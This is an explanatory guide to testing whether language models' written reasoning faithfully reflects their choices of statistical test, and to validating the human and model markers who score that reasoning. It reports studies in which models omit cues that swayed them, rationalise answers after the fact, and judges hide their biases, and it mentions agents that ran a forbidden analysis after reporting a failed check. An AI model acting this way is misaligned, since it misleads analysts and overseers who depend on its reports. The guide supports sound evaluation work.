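| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
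| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. This reliance was not closely related to accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved the score. Explanations could therefore affect a model's choices of statistical method even when an evaluator finds no effect on selection accuracy, because some choices may change for the better and others for the worse.

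Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning text helped through something other than its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. When another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit did not depend on the exact wording.

Larger models tended to rely on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. A larger model can more often answer correctly without written reasoning. Current models probably know which test suits a simple two-by-two table, so their reasoning about it may well be post-hoc, though it could still be accurate. A model might take the expected counts into account before it writes its first word and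 describe them afterwards. Cutting the reasoning would then not change its choice, but the choice would differ between two matched questions with different expected counts.

Altering a step can also give an ambiguous result. If the altered step gives the smallest expected count as 2.7 and the model recalculates it as 9.7, the model will keep the chi-square test for a good reason. The evaluator should read what the model writes after the altered step and count corrections separately.

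*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines this approach with the planted cue. The experimenters insert a reason into the model's working, for example that the model should leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, and then check whether the model discloses that reason. The paper's title states its conclusion. A statistical version would insert "I should avoid Fisher's exact test because readers may not know it" and then ask the model to justify its choice.

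These edits are possible with open-weight models. If a model's developer hides the reasoning, the evaluator can only paste an altered justification into a new prompt and ask the model which statistical test it supports. The model may then treat the justification as someone else's argument and examine it more critically than it would its own.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating an unmentioned cue as proof of unfaithful reasoning, because the reasoning may only be incomplete. An explanation is incomplete if the reasons it gives did contribute to the answer but it leaves out others, as any short explanation must. It is unfaithful if the stated reasons do not reflect how the model reached the answer.

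In the hospital example, the supervisor's preference might lead the model to play down the outlier, write that the stays are "roughly normal", and choose the t-test because of that judgement. The stated reason would then have affected the choice, but the model would have left out the preference that shaped its judgement. If the model would have chosen the t-test whatever it wrote about the data, the same sentence would be a rationalisation.

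Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual test with three small models and three types of cue. It labelled at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced this reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The reasoning had therefore influenced some answers even though it never mentioned the cue.

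They also measured how much of a cue's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p be the probability of the answer that the cue suggests:

direct effect = p(cue, old reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new reasoning) − p(no cue, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the cue, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the cue. Suppose the model in the hospital example gives the t-test a probability of 10% without the supervisor's preference. Adding the preference while keeping the old reasoning raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Pasting in the new reasoning without the preference raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the preference's influence would then come through what the model wrote.

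When the cue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. When the answer was in hidden data in the prompt, the direct effect was generally larger, because the model could copy that answer and rely less on its reasoning.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the cue:

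1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of replies that followed the cue, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n. For the professor cue, Google's small Gemma model reached almost 90% with 16 replies. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with k as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete, since the cue was mentioned when the model had more attempts. But this formula can never fall as k grows. If every question had the same chance of a mention, a chance of about 13% per reply would be enough to reach roughly 90% in 16 replies (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). An analyst usually reads only one reply, and at that rate most replies would not mention the professor.

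For the other two types of cue, the chance of a mention hardly rose with more replies in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference supports their distinction, though a very low chance of a mention in each reply would also produce little increase. Their judge was poor at recognising mentions, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so they repeated the dots test on reasoning that contained no words from the cue and reached the same conclusion.

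Their objection shows that an unmentioned cue doesn't prove the written reasons had no effect. The omission can still do harm, because an analyst who doesn't know that the supervisor's preference tipped the choice can't judge whether it should have. Whether the stated reasons had any effect of their own is a separate question, which a matched pair or an edit to the reasoning can test.

### Resampling from each step

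Resampling does not require the evaluator to write anything into the question or the reasoning. The model's reply is cut after each step, as before, but the model then continues from that point many times instead of once. The importance of a step is the change it makes to the chance of reaching the final choice:

importance = P(same choice, step included) − P(same choice, stopping before the step)

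Suppose a model recommends Fisher's exact test for the small scooter table. When its reply is cut off just before it states the smallest expected count, 30 of 50 continuations recommend Fisher's test. Once the reply includes "the smallest expected count is 2.35", 48 of 50 do, so the importance of that statement is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. A later sentence that says "Fisher's exact test is widely accepted" might leave the proportion at 0.96, which would give it an importance of zero.

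Du, Hoyle and colleagues (September 2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used this method to compare the steps that mattered with the steps that other models judged important. They mainly studied small Qwen models on mathematics problems and generated 50 continuations from each step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the test set for their smallest model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

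Similar sentences could have very different effects. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, doing so did not affect its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, it found a wrong sign in a point's position, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Model judges that read only the text were poor at finding the consequential steps. Du and colleagues scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect, but measurement noise limits the achievable score to roughly 0.5 or 0.6. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that limit on problems like those in the training set. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 when the final answer was wrong, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when it was right. These low scores are a reason to doubt that anyone can tell from the text whether an expected count affected a correct choice,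 even though a marker may be able to confirm that the count is true and relevant.

The researchers also applied the method to a planted cue, giving a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model 100 moral dilemmas in which most people blamed the narrator, along with a cue that the narrator was not to blame. The model judged the narrator not to blame 95% of the time with the cue and 37% without it. The share of replies containing at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue but only 15% with it, and even the steps that mentioned the cue often had no effect on the answer. A model can therefore mention a cue in text that has no effect on its answer, and it can also leave out a cue that influenced the answer.

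A step can be necessary even when its measured importance is zero. If a model always calculates the expected counts correctly, it will make the same choice when resampled from any earlier point, so writing out the calculation will not raise the probability of that choice, which is already close to 1. But the model might choose wrongly if an evaluator altered the result of the calculation. Resampling is therefore most useful when the model's choice varies between runs.

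*Thought Branches* (2025) uses resampling to find where a cue affects the reasoning. The cue might change how the model frames the question at the start, influence how it weighs the evidence at the end, or add a small bias at many points. When the cue is the supervisor's preference, resampling could show whether the model first played down the outlier or described it fairly and then ignored it.

The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of steps. A reply with 20 steps needs about 1,000 continuations, and a reasoning model's working can have hundreds of steps. The method makes sense for a research team studying a few puzzling cases, but few analysts would use it to choose a test for one survey.

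### Tests on statistical choices

None of the faithfulness experiments described here asked a model to choose a statistical method. They used questions on algebra, general knowledge, science, logic and moral judgement, mostly with a fixed list of answers. The rates at which models mentioned cues or relied on their reasoning may be quite different for an open question about a dataset.

Two results from earlier sections come closer to testing this. Peng and colleagues' quality-control agents reported a failed check and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway, so the stated result evidently did not determine the next step. The two StatQA replies described both the Pokémon traits and the crop figures as normally distributed. They look like a failed matched pair, but the questions also differ in subject and data, so they are not a clean test of the label.

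A first experiment on statistical choices would not need special access. An evaluator could ask each of 50 questions twice in its original form, once with a cited condition changed, and once with an irrelevant detail changed, for a total of 200 replies. Testing a version with a planted cue would add another 50. The evaluator should choose which cited condition to change after reading the model's first justification, because the model may rely on a different condition from the one in the answer key.

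An analyst with a single dataset can try one pair of prompts before relying on the model's reasons. For the scooter survey, the analyst would open a new chat, give the same four counts and state that the researchers questioned the same children before and after they took up scooters. If the model still recommends the chi-square test, its earlier remark that riders and non-riders were different children probably did not determine its choice.

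## Checking the people and models that mark the reasoning

Soundness scores depend on the marker, whether a statistician, a student or a model judge (a language model that scores another model's work). A marker influenced by confident prose may pass a justification that misstates the rule about expected counts. The evaluator can test for this by comparing different markers' scores and by giving markers justifications with known errors.

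### Double marking and agreement

In blind double marking, two markers score the same justifications without seeing each other's marks. The evaluator should also hide the prompt and the model's name, because a marker who expects step-by-step answers to be better may score them higher.

Marking the justification before the chosen method also helps. For *EngTrace*, a benchmark of engineering problems, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts label 300 model answers step by step. The correctness of the final answer almost fully predicted whether the experts judged the reasoning sound. This may be fair in engineering, where a flawed step usually makes the result wrong, but a correct choice of statistical test is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

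Two markers will agree on some justifications by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if each marker kept the same overall pass rate but gave out marks at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two markers score 100 justifications:

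| | B: sound | B: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A: unsound | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 75, so pₒ = 0.75. The agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47. For comparison, when Gull and colleagues' experts blindly re-labelled some answers, kappa between their first and second labels was 0.83. Two markers with a kappa of 0.47 should discuss where they differ and rewrite the marking rules before they continue.

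Kappa can also be low when markers mostly agree, because nearly every justification is sound. If, out of 100 justifications, both markers pass 90, both reject 2 and each passes 4 that the other rejects, they agree on 92%. But each marker passes 94% overall, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29. Gull and colleagues had the same problem when experts reviewed the templates behind their questions. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two markers, was 0.59, while Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.91. An evaluator should therefore publish the full table of marks along with kappa.

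High agreement doesn't show that the markers are right. Two markers who both think the chi-square rule applies to observed counts will agree with each other and make the same mistakes.

### Planted errors

To find out whether markers are right, the evaluator needs justifications with known errors. The evaluator takes justifications that a statistician has confirmed as sound, copies each one and falsifies one condition in the copy. For the scooter table with 34 children and five non-riders, the sound version is the earlier justification for Fisher's exact test, which cites the separate groups and the smallest expected count of 2.35. The altered copies could be:

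| Change | New text | Correct mark |
|---|---|---|
| False value | The smallest expected count is 3.25 | Reject |
| False rule | The chi-square test needs every observed count to be at least 5 | Reject |
| False design | The researchers questioned each child twice | Reject |
| Harmless edit | The same two reasons in reverse order | Accept |

Every copy still recommends Fisher's test, so a marker can't find the error by checking the choice of method. The evaluator shuffles the copies with the originals and doesn't reveal how many contain errors. The result is the difference between two rates:

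Δ = share of falsified justifications rejected − share of sound justifications rejected

A marker who rejects 40 of 50 falsified justifications and 10 of 50 sound ones has a Δ of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A marker who rejects all 100 catches every error but has a Δ of 1.00 − 1.00 = 0.

The marker should also have to name the falsified condition, because a marker who rejects the reasoning on other grounds is right only by luck. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies this rule to model judges, giving a judge's explanation credit only if it identifies the planted error. A general remark that the answer is inaccurate gets no credit.

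The two rates can also correct a result. The marker above passes 80% of sound justifications and 20% of unsound ones. If 65% of a model's real justifications pass, the share s that is truly sound satisfies:

0.65 = 0.80s + 0.20(1 − s), so s = 0.75

The correction assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones, which the evaluator can't take for granted.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used Δ to test six open-weight models as judges of medical AI agents. The agents looked up patient records and placed orders. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct runs, for example by deleting a required laboratory check or multiplying a dose by ten. The judges, told to examine each step, had these average results:

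| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's commands | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the records returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The judges were far more reliable when they had the records, but seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall. The reasoning lowered detection of misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation of a wrong number makes it seem that the number has been checked. A misreported expected count is the same kind of error, so a model judge should receive the data and the analysis output as well as the justification.

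Misstated rules are harder for model judges to catch. Gull and colleagues took 60 clean answers and misstated a criterion, rule or formula in each without changing any digits. Four model judges labelled at most about a third of these as errors, even with a reference solution. Arithmetic checks predictably caught none, since the digits were unchanged. Human experts did much better in a separate test, rejecting planted defects in question templates in all 60 readings, but those were different defects and the experts had more time with each item. Model judges may well miss a misstated rule such as "Every observed count must be at least 5", which contains no wrong digit.

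### Model judges on statistical answers

*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) compared model judges with human markers on answers to statistics questions. Five small models, including versions with extra training on statistics, answered 50 questions on topics such as probability, regression and hypothesis testing. Several people, including PhD students in statistics, scored each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness (40% of the total), explanation (35%) and reasoning (25%). They sometimes disagreed substantially, mostly on explanation and reasoning, so Nagarkar and colleagues averaged their scores.

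Three of the models then served as judges. They received the question, a correct solution, the answer and the same scoring rules. The researchers also tried automatic measures of similarity to the correct solution. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, while SBERT and BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning. These are the results for the weighted total:

| Scorer | Average distance from human score | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the same order |
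|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.09 | 0.10 | 55% |
| SBERT | 1.18 | 0.08 | 54% |
| BERTScore | 1.07 | 0.02 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Mistral, extra training | 0.65 | 0.48 | 74% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, extra training | 0.63 | 0.54 | 77% |

The last column is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the correlation. The similarity measures ranked two answers in the same order as people did barely more often than chance. The best model judge did so about three times in four, which is good enough to compare averages over many answers but not to decide whether a single justification is sound.

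DeepSeek gave the best answers of the five models, with a human score of 4.44, but was the worst judge, so a model that solves problems well may still mark them poorly. The judges were also too generous to wrong answers. In one question, a gambler starts with $50, bets $1 on each toss of a fair coin and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 50/200 = 0.25. One model used an irrelevant method and got 0.05. DeepSeek gave this answer 3.5 for each aspect and called it "mostly correct", then made its own mistake about the gambler's starting position. It gave a flawless answer to another question 4.5, only one point more.

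All three judges are small by current standards, so a leading model would probably do better. The paper's method is still worth copying, especially printing the judges' comments, where readers can see errors that the correlations don't show.

To validate the judge for its open tasks, *StatABench* tested three leading models on a subset of reports that people had also scored. Average Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Grok-4, so the researchers chose Gemini. Before calculating kappa, they sorted the scores into 12 equal bands, so scores in adjacent bands counted as full disagreement.

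A kappa of 0.51 is hard to interpret because it pools the judge with the human raters. The paper's formula has four raters including the judge, although the main text mentions four human raters. With three people and one judge, three of the six pairs of raters are pairs of people. If the people always agreed with one another and the judge never agreed with them, kappa would still be about 0.45 when scores are spread evenly over the bands. The gap between Gemini and the other two candidates is better evidence because only the judge changed. Separate kappas between the judge and each person would have been clearer.

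Agreement also varied by criterion. For one agent's reports, kappa was 0.70 for how well the modelling was grounded and 0.09 for practicality, although the average practicality scores were close (91 from the judge and 87 from the people). Kappa may again be low because almost every report scored highly.

As a further check, the researchers had Gemini score reports by a stronger and a weaker model on three tasks. The stronger model scored higher on all seven criteria, with p = 0.016, the smallest p-value that a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for seven pairs. But Gemini scored the same few reports on every criterion, so the seven comparisons aren't independent. A judge that rewarded polished writing might also have preferred the stronger model. The researchers didn't test whether Gemini would notice a planted statistical error.

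### Do markers know the statistics?

A marker can follow the scoring rules carefully and still not understand the statistics. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether models treat p = 0.05 as a sharp divide between an effect and no effect. In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover on A. Other questions asked the model to describe a study's results or advise which drug to prescribe. The researchers changed only the p-value between versions of a question and asked each version 100 times. They tested 12 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models in 2024, and later OpenAI's o3 Mini.

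On the recovery question, every version of ChatGPT gave markedly different answers at p = 0.049 and p = 0.051. McShane and colleagues regard "more likely on A" as correct at any p-value, because with no prior information the probability that A is better is about 1 − p/2. This is a Bayesian argument, and some statisticians would rather say that the data can't show whether A is better when p is large. But the probability is 0.9755 at p = 0.049 and 0.9745 at p = 0.051, so no school of statistics would justify opposite answers.

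Including the American Statistical Association's warning against relying only on a threshold didn't help. Claude 3 Haiku had answered the recovery question consistently until the researchers added the warning. When asked for explanations, the models tended to cite the threshold, and they still mentioned statistical significance when the question gave no p-value. The o3 Mini model, which reasons before answering, showed the same divide on the recovery and prescription questions.

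All these models are now old, and current ones may do better. A judge with this habit could accept "p = 0.07, so scooters have no effect on knee pain" and reject a more careful statement that the survey provides some evidence but not enough. The claim of no effect would make a good planted error.

Two other studies gave models false statements about p-values, confidence intervals and related ideas. Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, presented 26 of them to GPT-4 and two Llama models. One prompt explained that the context was hypothesis testing, and the other asked only whether the statement was true:

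| Prompt | Statement rejected | Explanation fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| With context | 97% | 85% |
| Without context | 73% | 54% |

When it had the context, the smallest model rejected every statement, but its explanation was correct for only 81% of them. A judge's verdict can therefore be right even when its comments mislead the analyst.

The 2026 preprint *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* reports a similar gap. It tested six model configurations on 25 false statements, asking for either labels alone or corrections. The models rejected most of the statements but repeatedly accepted some, particularly when all 25 came in one message. Sending one statement at a time greatly reduced these errors. But when the models correctly rejected a statement, their explanations often introduced new fallacies, such as neglecting a test's assumptions or reading too much into a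 confidence interval. An evaluator should therefore give a model judge one condition at a time and not rely on its comments as teaching material.

Every statement in both studies was false, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored perfectly. Neither study can show how often a model would reject a true statement. A quiz for markers should therefore mix true and false statements.

Human markers need to take the quiz too. McShane and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Haller and Krauss, who showed psychologists six false statements about a p-value of 0.01. Only 6 of 30 people who taught statistics, 4 of 39 other lecturers and professors, and none of 44 students recognised all six as false.

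### Length and fluency

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how judges react to written reasoning. Each judge marked 500 answers to factual questions, first without and then with the reasoning that had produced them. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Converting the reported figures into the two rates used for planted errors gives:

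| Judge | Reasoning shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 50% | 16% | 35 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 14% | 4% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 55% | 9% | 46 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 77% | 25% | 52 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 71% | 9% | 62 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 92% | 44% | 48 points |

The small Qwen model accepted almost any answer that came with reasoning. Claude became stricter when shown reasoning and rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but only because most of the answers were wrong. The same strictness would have lowered its accuracy on a set of mostly sound justifications. Strong judges could also accept answers too readily, since reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge accept more of them.

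Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. They also tested a version in which all four were false. The interruption lowered acceptance more than the falsehoods did. On a second set of answers, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% with the true sentences and to 48% with the false ones. GPT-4o's rate fell from 49% to 18% with the true sentences and to 23% with the false ones.

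*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists other known biases, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and majority opinions. It finds that judges which reason before giving a verdict are better at ignoring length and order. The judges in Tu and colleagues' experiment had to answer immediately, which may have made them easier to sway.

A judge's stated reasons do not reliably reveal such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often rely on superficial cues without acknowledging them, much as models do when they answer questions. A direct test is to write a short and a long version of every sound and falsified justification, using accurate padding for the extra length. If the long versions pass more often, the marker is rewarding length.

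### Effects on human readers

Analysts who read a model's explanation are also marking its reasoning, usually without knowing the correct answer. In a controlled experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation gave the right answer 17.2% of the time, less often than those who saw none. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

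*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had a more encouraging result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test:

| Help from the model | Agreed with correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, so a careful reader can spot a bad explanation. Readers can check a justification for a statistical test in the same way only if they have the data, know the study design and understand the rule. Even on the LSAT, people failed to recover from more than half of the model's wrong answers. Analysts can guard against bad explanations by writing down the design and the expected counts before they read the model's reasons.

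### Dividing the work

Ghafouri's best results came from combining the model judges with a rule-based program that had access to the full patient record. Together they detected 97% of the planted errors. The benchmark's own grader, by contrast, had accepted all 38 runs with a missing laboratory check. A similar division would suit justifications for statistical methods:

| Marker | Task | Example from the scooter survey |
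|---|---|---|
| Code | Check every fact that the data can settle | Recalculate the smallest expected count |
| Model judge | Screen for missing conditions, contradictions and misstated rules | Flag a rule about observed counts |
| Statistician | Decide disputed conditions and check a random sample | Decide whether Haber's minimum should apply |

The code should run before the judge, so that the judge receives correct values and doesn't have to calculate them. The judge's flags should be checked again before they affect the mark. In *EngTrace*, only 7 of the judge's 15 flags on steps behind correct answers identified real errors.

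The statistician's sample must include justifications that passed both earlier checks, because those checks can miss most flaws. In the same study, the arithmetic check and the model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps in reasoning that reached a correct answer.

Suppose 310 of 400 justifications pass the code and the judge, and the statistician reads 60 of these at random. If three are unsound, then about 16 of the 310 (5%) probably contain errors that the earlier checks missed. If all 60 are sound, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%. The evaluator should draw a new sample and repeat the planted-error test whenever the judge model or its prompt changes, because the old error rates may no longer apply.
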